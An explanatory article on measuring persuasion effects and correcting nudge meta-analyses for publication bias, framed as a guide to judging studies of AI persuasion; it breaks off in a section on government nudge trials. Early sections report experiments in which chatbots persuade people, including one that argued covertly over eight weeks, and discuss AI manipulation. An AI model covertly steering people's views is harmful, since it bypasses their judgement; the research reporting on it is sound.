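# Estimating how well AI persuades and manipulates: lessons from the shrinking effects of nudges

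## What a persuasion effect is and how it is expressed in numbers

Persuasion research measures how far a message or a conversation changes what people think or do. Advertisers and political scientists were running such tests a century ago, on classified ads and on cards reminding people to register to vote. In the past few years researchers have tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way, and the published effects now look large. A neighbouring field studies nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Published estimates of their effects were once also large, but they fell sharply when statisticians corrected for unpublished results and government teams ran large trials.

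The size of a persuasion effect depends a great deal on the set-up. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly whenever the topic came up moved it by 1 point. Both figures come from the same experiment, so a difference between research teams can't explain the gap. Interpreting these figures, and judging whether either predicts effects outside the experiment, takes some statistics.

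### From an experiment to an estimate

In a randomized experiment, people are randomly assigned either to a treatment group, which here talks with a persuasive AI, or to a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, their stubbornness and even traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them is due either to the treatment or to chance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is a typical example. Participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics on a percentage scale, and a language model tried to persuade some of them. The persuasive effect was the treatment group's mean opinion afterwards minus the control group's.

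Take an invented example with 500 people in each group. The control group averages 50 on a 0 to 100 scale and the treatment group 55, so the effect size is 5 points. Individual answers spread widely around those averages: their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean, is 25. A rerun with 1,000 new people would give a somewhat different effect, and the standard error is the typical size of that wobble:

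$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{25^2}{500} + \frac{25^2}{500}} \approx 1.6$$

A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 1.9 to 8.1 points. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this interval excludes zero. Many papers report the interval but not the standard error, which readers can calculate by dividing the interval's width by 3.92 (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*).

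*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% describes the method: across many valid experiments, 95% of the intervals contain the true effect. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between 1.9 and 8.1. An experiment is valid here only if the calculation's assumptions hold, including that nobody picked the analysis for its result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

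Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true effect is 5 points, the experiment above has about an 88% chance of a significant result. With 100 people per group, the chance drops to about 29%. The standard error rises to 3.5 points, so an estimate in the expected direction must be about 7 points or more to be significant, and every such estimate overstates the true effect of 5 points. Larger samples fix this. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect takes about 390 people per group, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point effect takes about 9,800.

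Preregistration means that researchers publicly record their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before they collect the data. If they measure ten opinions and report only the one that moved, they break the assumption that analyses weren't picked for their results, and readers can detect this by checking the public plan. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with canvassers, debaters and other human persuaders. The data cover 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Several conversations with one person are not independent evidence, so an analysis that treated each as coming from a different participant could easily produce intervals that are too narrow.

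A plan can also set the smallest effect worth caring about, as *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) did. Conversations with a model that had not been told to argue for a side had no detectable effect. This null result was informative because the confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude even the smallest effect set in the plan.

Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. Most methods are variations on a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*. A common weight is one divided by the squared standard error. Suppose a small study finds an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 4, and a large one finds 2 points with a standard error of 1. The weights are 1/16 and 1, so the pooled estimate is about 2.4 points, compared with 5 for a plain average. This weighting reduces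 the influence of noisy small studies, but it doesn't correct for unpublished results, which need separate correction methods.

Results can also differ between studies by more than sampling error would produce, because the true effects differ. This is called heterogeneity, and an average can hide a lot of it. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) discusses a collection of nudge studies whose average effect, under a severe correction for missing results, was 0.08 standard deviations. The effects in 95% of the studies lay within 1.00 standard deviation of that average, though some of the spread may come from selective publication. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI persuaded about as well as humans on average. The individual results varied widely,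 mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, so the average doesn't describe any particular chatbot very well.

### One result in several units

Experimenters use different scales, so they often divide the difference in means by the standard deviation of the outcome. The result is a standardized effect, written d (or g, after a small-sample correction). A 5-point shift on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 is d = 5/25 = 0.2. But d also depends on how much people's opinions vary. In a group with a standard deviation of 15, the same 5-point shift is d = 0.33. *GRADE guidelines*, a series for people who assess medical evidence, lists this sensitivity to differences between populations among the drawbacks of the method.

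Getting from d to a share of people takes a model. Assume that opinions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that everyone above some cut-off supports a policy. If support stands at 50% and the whole curve shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, support rises to about 58%:

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.50) + 0.2\right) = \Phi(0.2) \approx 0.58$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. So a shift of 5 points on the opinion scale corresponds to 8 percentage points more supporters. Persuasion papers use "percentage points" for both. Neither number is the share of people who changed their minds, because a mean shift of 5 points could come from everybody moving 5 points or from one person in ten moving 50.

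The gain also depends on the starting share. When that share is 10%, the same d of 0.2 adds only about 4 percentage points, because fewer people are near the cut-off. A table in the handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, converts a d of 0.2 into 6 points, which is what the normal model gives for a starting share of about 20%.

Real data may not fit the model. Kalla and colleagues estimate the effect of the open conversation at 0.36 standard deviations, which under the model would raise a 50% share to about 64%, a gain of 14 points. They report a gain of 21 points on a yes-or-no policy question. Perhaps many participants were close to the threshold between yes and no, or answers to that question changed more than the rest of the attitude measure. The open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the covert chatbot in standard deviations (0.36 against 0.034) and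 21 times the effect in rounded percentage points.

Relative figures are the easiest to misread. A rise from 10% to 12% is 2 percentage points and also "20% more". In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a static AI-written message, which made it "41% more persuasive". The static message therefore moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41). Effects of 0.1 and 0.141 points would also give a 41% difference.

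For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, and the ratio compares the odds in two groups. Deeks and colleagues call it the hardest summary statistic to understand. For example, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports its main persuasion result as an odds ratio of 1.48, with an interval from 1.28 to 1.72, and also as a gain of 3.5 percentage points. If answers had been evenly split beforehand, that ratio would mean a gain of nearly 10 points. The average gain is smaller, probably because many answers were already very likely or very unlikely, and in those cases the same odds ratio corresponds to a smaller change in points. The paper compares its result with campaign advertising, which moved vote choice by 0.7 points in earlier research. The chatbot's gain is five times as large,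 but the two effects aren't comparable even though both are in percentage points, because agreeing with a chatbot's political position and choosing a candidate are different outcomes.

Economists have a further measure, the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use it to estimate how many people change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not have acted anyway:

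$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

The y terms are the shares who act in the treatment and control groups, the e terms are the shares who receive the message, and y₀ is the share who would act with no message at all. In their example, mailers raise turnout by 1 point. If only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% would have voted regardless, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. They also cite a real case from 1998, in which canvassers in New Haven raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. Because the canvassers reached only 27% of the households assigned to them, the persuasion rate was 15.6%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* warns that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate. The formula also divides out exposure, meaning how many people receive the message and how often, but an estimate of a message's effect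 on an election has to include it.

| Unit | From 10% to 12% | From 50% to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 | 8 |
| Relative increase | 20% | 16% |
| Odds ratio | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| d, under the normal model | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Persuasion rate, if the message reaches all of the treatment group and none of the control group | 2.2% | 16% |

Only the relative increase makes the rise from 10% to 12% look like the bigger effect.

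### Nudge, persuasion and manipulation

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, defined a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, gives the examples of making people organ donors unless they opt out and reminding them to book a dental check-up. He distinguishes nudging from informing, persuading and coercing, though some authors count a nutrition label as an informational nudge. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* cites a stricter definition by Hansen, under which a nudge must work independently of factual information and rational argument.

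Persuasion is changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, mainly by offering reasons. People can inspect those reasons and reject them, as Simon (2026) stresses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, for example by deceit or by exploiting a vulnerability. Some researchers define persuasion more broadly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow include any message, informative or not, from a sender with a potential interest in changing someone's behaviour. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the term to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in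 the same session.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that stress bypassing reason (often because the influence is hidden), trickery or pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. For example, nagging and guilt trips can seem manipulative without being hidden, and peer pressure can seem so without involving trickery. A chatbot that covertly argues for a policy using only true statements would be manipulative if manipulation is hidden influence, but perhaps not if it is trickery.

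Whether nudges are manipulative is also disputed. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate is accurate but still steers the patient, and there is no consensus on which psychological mechanisms turn such steering into manipulation. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they know about the nudge. If that finding holds up, nudges do not rely on concealment to work.

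An effect size measures how far opinion moved, so it can't show whether a chatbot produced a 5-point shift with sound evidence or with evidence it made up.

### How far nudges are a guide

Research on nudges developed under conditions similar to those of research on AI persuasion. Nudges and additional chatbot conversations are both often very cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning on cost. Cheap interventions also encourage many small experiments. Dung reports that academic nudge trials averaged 484 participants, against 10,006 in trials run by two large American nudge units. Policymakers have taken an interest in both fields. They adopted nudges early, and the European Commission has proposed banning certain AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort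 people's behaviour. This attention probably favours findings of large effects, whether readers hope for them, as with nudges, or fear them, as many do with AI.

The comparison with nudges is weaker on study size. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 7,000 participants and preregistered their plans, so selective publication, which inflates the effects reported from small studies, has much less room to distort their results. Missing studies can't explain the gap between 21 points and 1 either, since both numbers come from the same preregistered experiment, which measured them in different kinds of encounter. As Kalla and colleagues point out, a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A cafeteria shelf, by contrast, is seen by everyone who queues for lunch.

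The mechanisms also differ, since a nudge alters the setting of a choice while a conversation gives reasons and adapts to the person. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an AI system can adjust its approach to each reply and work in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps over a long exchange. There is some evidence that format matters, including the advantage of conversations over static messages. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage over expert humans to how much information it can deploy quickly, because coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A nudge such as rearranging a cafeteria shelf has no equivalent to this. Dividing every AI persuasion result by the factor by which nudge effects shrank would therefore be a guess, and could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

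## How correcting for unpublished results shrank the estimated effect of nudges

Estimates of how well nudges work fell because the published studies were not a fair sample of all the studies researchers had run. Journals favoured results in which a nudge worked, and many experiments were so small that they could detect a modest effect only by overestimating it. Together, these two problems can inflate the average estimated effect several times over, even if every team reports its data honestly.

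### The significance filter

Suppose a nudge has a true effect of d = 0.10 and many teams test it, each with 50 people in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. The standard error of each estimate is about √(2/50), or 0.20. To be significant in the expected direction, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.20, or about 0.39, which is nearly four times the true effect. About 7 studies in 100 manage this by luck. If only those reach a journal, the average published effect is

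$$E[\hat d \mid \text{significant}] = \delta + SE \times \frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\delta}{SE}$$

Here δ is the true effect, φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(c) is the share of the curve below c. The formula gives an average of 0.48. With 2,000 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.03 and about 89% of studies are significant. Those studies average 0.11, so the filter inflates the estimate only slightly.

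In the small studies, the average significant positive estimate hardly depends on the true effect. It is 0.47 if the nudge does nothing and 0.50 if the true effect is 0.20, so someone who sees only these results can't tell a useless nudge from a decent one. Pooling more of them doesn't help, because the average of 200 results selected this way has a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. *Meta-analyses triggered by previous (false-)significant findings* uses the same kind of calculation to work out how far chance findings bias a meta-analysis when there is no true effect.

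Some null results do get published, but researchers who need a significant result can often find one by trying another outcome or subgroup. In *Nick Brown writes*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2022) describes a feedback loop in which researchers who think large effects are normal design small studies, those studies can detect only large effects, and the published results then seem to confirm what the researchers believed.

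### The 2021 meta-analysis and its correction

The best-known estimate of the effect of nudges comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), published in PNAS. It pooled more than 450 effects from over 200 studies with 2.1 million participants, and sorted the nudges into three categories. "Information" nudges make facts easier to see or understand, such as a utility's letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. "Structure" nudges rearrange the options, for example by making organ donation the default. "Assistance" nudges help people act on intentions they already have, mostly through reminders and commitments. The average effect was d = 0.45, and it was largest for structure nudges and for food choices.

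Mertens and colleagues found publication bias in the nudge studies. Studies with larger standard errors reported larger effects, as expected when weak results go unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the average effect from 0.45 to 0.31 assuming moderate bias, and to 0.03 assuming severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case, described the bias as moderate, and kept the uncorrected 0.45 as their headline estimate. Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician whom Gelman quotes in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, objected to headlining the uncorrected average, a common practice in meta-analysis. She argued that researchers who adjusted for differences between groups in a study without random assignment would never put the unadjusted figure in their abstract.

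Within days of publication, Aaron Charlton and Nick Brown noticed that the data included 11 papers by Brian Wansink, a food researcher whose Cornell laboratory had faced repeated accusations of scientific misconduct. One was the paper reporting the "bottomless soup bowl" experiment. The data also included laboratory experiments from a paper co-written by Dan Ariely, which a journal had retracted after other researchers exposed fake data in its field experiment. Mertens and colleagues replied on Gelman's blog that they had excluded Wansink's retracted papers and the discredited field experiment. They said they had no objective rule for excluding unretracted work, and that dropping all of Wansink's papers did not change the pattern of results.

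PNAS published a *Correction for Mertens et al., The effectiveness of nudging* in 2022. According to the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3*, the new data file changed 50 effect sizes, mostly by small amounts, and removed a few that came from a retracted study. The corrected data contain 447 effects with an average of 0.43, and the estimate assuming severe publication bias rose from 0.03 to 0.08. So the discredited papers did not account for the large average. Gelman had already said that he would not have believed the result even without the 12 discredited papers, because the other 200 or so had passed through the same filter.

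### Methods for detecting missing studies

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on an inverted vertical axis, so the largest studies are at the top. Large studies land close to the true effect and small ones scatter widely to both sides, so a complete literature looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results went unpublished, the lower left corner is empty. That corner can also be empty when every study was published, because small studies often test stronger interventions than large ones. A team that expects a big effect needs fewer participants, and a small trial may deliver its nudge more carefully. Funnel plots are also hard to judge by eye. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers could not identify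 publication bias this way.

Egger's test replaces the eye with a regression. The analyst fits a straight line through the dots, giving precise studies more weight:

$$d_i = a + b \times SE_i + \text{error}$$

Without small-study bias, the slope b should be close to zero. In the corrected nudge data it is 2.10, so each 0.1 increase in a study's standard error goes with an average increase of 0.21 in its reported effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) point out in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that, by a published rule of thumb, a slope this large indicates severe bias. For comparison, the slope would be about 2.3 if nudges did nothing and only significant positive results were published. But the test relies on the same assumption as the funnel plot, has little power when there are few studies, and doesn't produce a corrected effect.

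Trim-and-fill produces a corrected average. The analyst removes the most extreme small studies on the crowded side, recalculates the centre, and repeats this until the remaining dots are symmetrical. The analyst then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average. If the centre settles at 0.1, for example, a removed study at 0.7 gets a counterpart at −0.5. The method assumes that the full set of studies would be symmetrical and that the missing ones had the most extreme unwelcome effects. If journals filter by significance, many of the missing studies are near zero instead, and the method usually corrects too little. When the true effects differ a lot, it can also add studies when none are missing. The correction can even raise the average. In *Using Meta-Analysis and Propensity Score Methods to Assess Treatment Effects*,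 which concerns reading instruction, filling in one study raised it from 0.52 to 0.55.

### Methods for correcting the average

PET-PEESE starts from the line in Egger's test. The precision-effect test (PET) uses the line's intercept a, which is the effect predicted for an infinitely large study, with a standard error of zero. But a straight line has the wrong shape when the effect is real, because large studies then detect it almost every time, and filtering out nonsignificant results hardly distorts their average. The precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) therefore regresses effects on the squared standard error, so that the curve flattens as the standard error approaches zero.

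The example with two study sizes shows what each method gets wrong. The last two columns of this table come from fitting the PET line and the PEESE curve through the average significant results:

| True effect | Average with 50 per group | Average with 2,000 per group | PET estimate | PEESE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

PET is accurate when the nudge does nothing but corrects too much when it works. PEESE is more accurate for nudges that work, but corrects too little for those that don't. Analysts therefore usually run PET first and switch to PEESE only if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero. With few or noisy studies, PET's estimate of 0.04 in the bottom row might well not be significant, and the analyst would report less than half of the true effect. Both methods also extrapolate, which is risky if all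 the studies are small, and both give wrong estimates if larger studies tested weaker interventions.

A simpler approach is to discard the small studies. The weighted average of the adequately powered (WAAP) provisionally assumes that the ordinary pooled estimate is correct, keeps only the studies with at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and averages those. It requires enough large studies. If the pooled estimate is too high, the average will include some underpowered studies.

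Selection models describe how a study's result affects its chance of being published. The analyst assumes a distribution for the true effects, usually a normal curve, and a publication probability that jumps at certain p-values, such as 0.05. In the example with 50 people per group, 7% of all studies are significant in the expected direction. If journals publish all of those and one in ten of the rest, the significant share of published studies rises to about 44%. The analyst starts from the published results and fits the model by finding the combination of true effects and publication probabilities that makes the observed mix most likely. Mertens and colleagues used a variant in which the analyst sets the probabilities in advance, so they had one figure for moderate bias and another for severe bias. The Andrews–Kasy method estimates the probabilities from the data.

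These models handle true differences between studies better than trim-and-fill does, but their estimates depend on the assumed distribution of effects and on placing the jumps correctly. Trying several analyses until one is significant causes a further problem. It changes the published estimates as well as which studies appear, and the usual models account only for missing studies.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, combines the estimates of many models instead of relying on one. The models differ in whether they include an average effect, whether they include heterogeneity, and how they treat publication bias. Some assume no bias, and others correct for it using selection models, PET or PEESE. The final estimate is an average, weighted by how well each model predicted the data. If a no-effect model predicts the data three times as well as a model that estimates 0.20, and both started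 with equal weight, they end with weights of 75% and 25%, and the average is 0.05. The ratio of three to one is a Bayes factor. Values near 1 mean that the data don't favour either model, and by convention values above 3 count as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence. Averaging protects against one badly chosen model, but not against an error that all the models share, such as a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution of true effects.

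There is some evidence that such corrections work in practice. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power*, a study of ecology, cites a comparison of ordinary meta-analyses with registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. The ordinary meta-analyses substantially overestimated effects, and corrections could remove the difference. The same paper mentions an investigation of 433 psychological meta-analyses in which correction lowered the estimates only slightly, so these methods do not always produce a large drop.

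### What the corrections did to the nudge estimate

Maier and colleagues applied RoBMA to the corrected data, and the average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. RoBMA could not then handle several effects from the same study in its selection models, so they ran the analysis twice, once treating all effects as independent and once keeping only the most precise effect from each study. The second run gave 0.11. The brackets in this table contain 95% credible intervals, the ranges that hold the true average with 95% probability if the models and their starting assumptions are right:

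| Nudges | Uncorrected | Corrected, all effects | Corrected, most precise effect per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.19) |
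| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.64) |
| Environment | 0.48 | 0.01 (−0.18 to 0.25) | 0.00 (−0.44 to 0.34) |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Prosocial | 0.32 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.05) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.27) |
| Other | 0.40 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.33) | 0.04 (−0.22 to 0.40) |

Many of the intervals end at exactly zero because the models that assume no average effect receive so much weight. The evidence against an average effect is strong for information nudges and for nudges in finance. It is inconclusive for structure nudges, which include defaults, and the interval there includes both negligible and large average effects. The estimate for food nudges depends heavily on which effects the analysis includes. For nudges as a whole, the data were neutral in the first run (a Bayes factor of 0.95) and favoured an average effect by about three to one in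 the second. The letter's title, which begins "No evidence for nudging", fits the first run better than the second.

Szaszi and colleagues tried three other methods on the same data. The Andrews–Kasy model gave an average effect of −0.01, WAAP gave 0.07 and trim-and-fill gave 0.08, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The 95% intervals for WAAP and trim-and-fill just exclude zero, while the Andrews–Kasy interval includes it. All three intervals end at or below 0.14, about a third of the uncorrected estimate.

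Bakdash and Marusich plotted the effects by domain instead of calculating a corrected average. They found that the distribution in finance, food, prosocial behaviour and the "other" group stops abruptly at zero or slightly below it, with a long tail of large positive effects. The health and environment studies contained only a handful of slightly negative effects. Bakdash and Marusich also found that, even before any correction, 63% of all effects were smaller than the average of 0.43, and 73% in the health domain. In their published reply to the letters, Mertens and colleagues accepted that the literature has a publication bias problem.

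### The dispute over averaging unlike nudges

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, rejected both the original average and the corrected ones. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies with the smallest and largest effects among reminders and among food nudges. The smallest reminder effect, −0.12, came from a study of 84 Danish students, some of whom saw the vegetarian option labelled "dish of the day". Four of the 37 students who saw the label chose that option, compared with seven of the 47 who didn't, and the researchers had not randomly assigned the students as individuals. The largest, 1.18, came from a trial in which researchers texted teenagers to go to bed on time. The texts had no significant effect on the 46 participants overall, but the meta-analysis used only the significant result for the 20 white participants. Mertens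 and colleagues had asked for the figures for the others and received no answer.

The food studies were no easier to combine. The smallest effect, −0.24, came from putting the vegetarian dishes in a separate section of a menu. The researchers had expected this to put diners off, so the effect could just as well have been coded as positive. The largest, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served 50% larger portions of pasta on some days, and people ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told the bloggers that it had not involved any nudging. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which is no use for predicting the effect of a new menu or portion size.

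Simmons and colleagues doubt the corrected averages too. Maier and colleagues' estimate for finance implies that no financial nudge has any true effect, including setting a default car insurance option and reminding people of an honour code for repaying a loan. Simmons and colleagues find it much more plausible that the corrections don't work. They also suggest that publication bias can make nudges look less effective than they are, because researchers may not bother to test nudges whose effects are obvious.

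The Maier team answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They had pooled unlike nudges because the original paper had done so, they wrote, and with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. They defended the average as the expected effect of a nudge about which nothing else is known, and as a check on small studies. The bedtime trial shows how the check works. Its estimate of 1.18 has a standard error of roughly 0.49. For assistance nudges, the corrected average is 0.005 and the standard deviation of the true effects is 0.117. Weighting each by its precision gives

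$$\frac{1.18/0.49^2 + 0.005/0.117^2}{1/0.49^2 + 1/0.117^2} \approx 0.07$$

An estimate of 0.07 is surely closer to the truth than 1.18, although the null result for the whole sample is reason enough for doubt. The calculation also assumes that bedtime texts resemble the other nudges in their category, which Simmons and colleagues dispute. They replied with the example of three structures that are 2 storeys, 2 metres and 2 Taylor Swifts high. The average height is 2 with no variation, but that average is meaningless because the units differ.

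The rejoinder also estimated how much the effects of nudges vary. After correction, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.32 around their average of 0.04, and 21.5% of them are larger than 0.3. So Maier and colleagues' own model does not support the claim that nudges never work. A Bayes factor in favour of a zero average is evidence only about the average. Suppose four nudges in five do nothing and the rest have an effect of 0.4. The average effect is then 0.08, but a government that could identify the nudges that work would get an effect five times as large.

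Some nudges probably do have effects that large. David Yeager, a psychologist whom Gelman quotes, says that studies of defaults and other one-off choices find effects of around d = 1. The highest estimates for home energy reports, which have to influence many small decisions over months, are about 0.02. A single overall estimate for nudges, whether 0.43 or 0.04, is therefore not very informative about defaults or energy reports.

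In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* objected to how the models assume effects are distributed. RoBMA and the selection model used by Szaszi and colleagues both assume that true effects follow a normal curve, and a normal curve centred near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Yet about 91% of the observed effects are positive. The models attribute the scarcity of negative results to researchers leaving them unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges have small positive effects, a few have large ones, and hardly any backfire. The post argues that the published effects can't show which explanation is right, so the near-zero average comes partly from the assumed symmetry.

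This is a good objection, but it doesn't remove the need for a correction. If most true effects were small and positive, sampling error alone would give many small studies negative estimates. With a true effect of 0.05 and 50 people per group, about 40% of estimates would fall below zero. Bakdash and Marusich found that the estimates stop abruptly at zero, which is hard to explain unless some unwelcome results are missing.

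The post also reports the average of the positive true effects alone, which is 0.26 under RoBMA and 0.44 under the selection model, and notes that the second figure is close to the original 0.43. That resemblance means little, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and nobody choosing a nudge knows in advance that its effect will be positive. Both figures also depend on the assumption of a normal curve, which the post criticizes.

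The post analyzes the positive results with z-curve, a method that doesn't need that assumption. It estimates their average true effect at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, and predicts that about 72% of the significant ones would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. The analysis showed no clear sign that non-significant positive results were missing, but the intervals are wide enough that many could be.

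The post's complaint that the 2022 letters left readers unaware of the heterogeneity is less fair. Maier and colleagues wrote that some nudges might work, and Szaszi and colleagues made the variation between nudges their main point. But neither letter reported the spread estimated by its own corrected model, and the figure for Maier and colleagues' model appeared only in the rejoinder. The post also explains that the pasta result was inflated because diners who cleared their plates all got the same score, which reduced the standard deviation and so raised d. For total calories in the meal, the effect was about 0.80.

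A government can't tell from these estimates which nudge to use. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that the same nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and useless or harmful in others, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. A commenter on Gelman's blog pointed to a source of bias that none of the corrections address. If a nudge is by definition something that predictably changes behaviour, researchers might not call a failed intervention a nudge, and a search for nudge studies would then miss it.

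### Later evidence, including climate interventions

Broader collections of studies also give small averages. A working paper listed by New Economics Papers (2025) pooled earlier meta-analyses of nudges and of boosts, which teach people to make better decisions. It found a corrected average effect of 0.063, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.08 and strong evidence that the effect is not zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes another synthesis that covered 14 meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies. Its corrected average for nudges was indistinguishable from zero. Both results can be right, because an average of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from zero if the estimate is imprecise.

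*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, May 2026) reanalysed 144 effects from 91 field studies. The interventions tried to get households and individuals to save energy or water, recycle, drive less and so on without paying them. The uncorrected average effect was −0.093, where negative values mean a benefit. A newer version of RoBMA, which can handle several effects from one study, moved the average to 0.000 and favoured a zero average by more than 60 to 1. František Bartoš worked on both this paper and the 2022 letter, so the two are not fully independent.

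In the raw data, studies with fewer than 100 people per group averaged an effect of −0.335, and those with more than 500 averaged −0.028, a twelfth as much. Publication bias would produce this gap, but so would keener volunteers or more intensive programmes in the small trials.

The estimate of exactly zero depends on PET, which received almost all of the weight in the averaging because it predicted the data best. When Hardaker and colleagues left out PET and PEESE and used only selection models, the average was −0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. For recycling, the choice of method changed the conclusion. The full set of models gave −0.020 and moderate evidence against an average effect, while the selection models alone gave −0.439 and odds of almost 30 to 1 in favour of an average effect. PET also corrects too much when a real effect exists, as it did in the example with a true effect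 of 0.10.

A small benefit, near the −0.028 from the largest studies, therefore remains possible. A trial needs about 40,100 participants to detect an effect of that size with 80% power, and only eight of the 17 effects in the large-study group came from larger samples. The interventions that Hardaker and colleagues class specifically as nudges contributed just 11 effects. After correction, the average of those effects shrank from −0.352 to −0.169, with an interval from −0.452 to zero, which is too wide to show whether nudges work.

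Dung warns that wrong assumptions about the extent of publication bias lead to wrong estimates, and recommends also relying on experiments that are free of this bias. Large government nudge trials come closest to being free of it.

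## What nudges achieved in large government trials

More than 200 teams worldwide, known as nudge units, test behavioural ideas for governments. Two in the United States gave outside researchers access to a record of every trial they had run since 2015. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found that the average nudge in this record raised take-up, the share of people who did what the agency wanted, by 1.4 percentage points. The average in comparable trials from academic journals was 8.7 points.

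### A record with nothing missing

The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mostly with cities. By July 2019 the two teams had run 165 trials on almost 37 million people. Most tested a reworded letter, email or postcard. One email, for example, urged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan.

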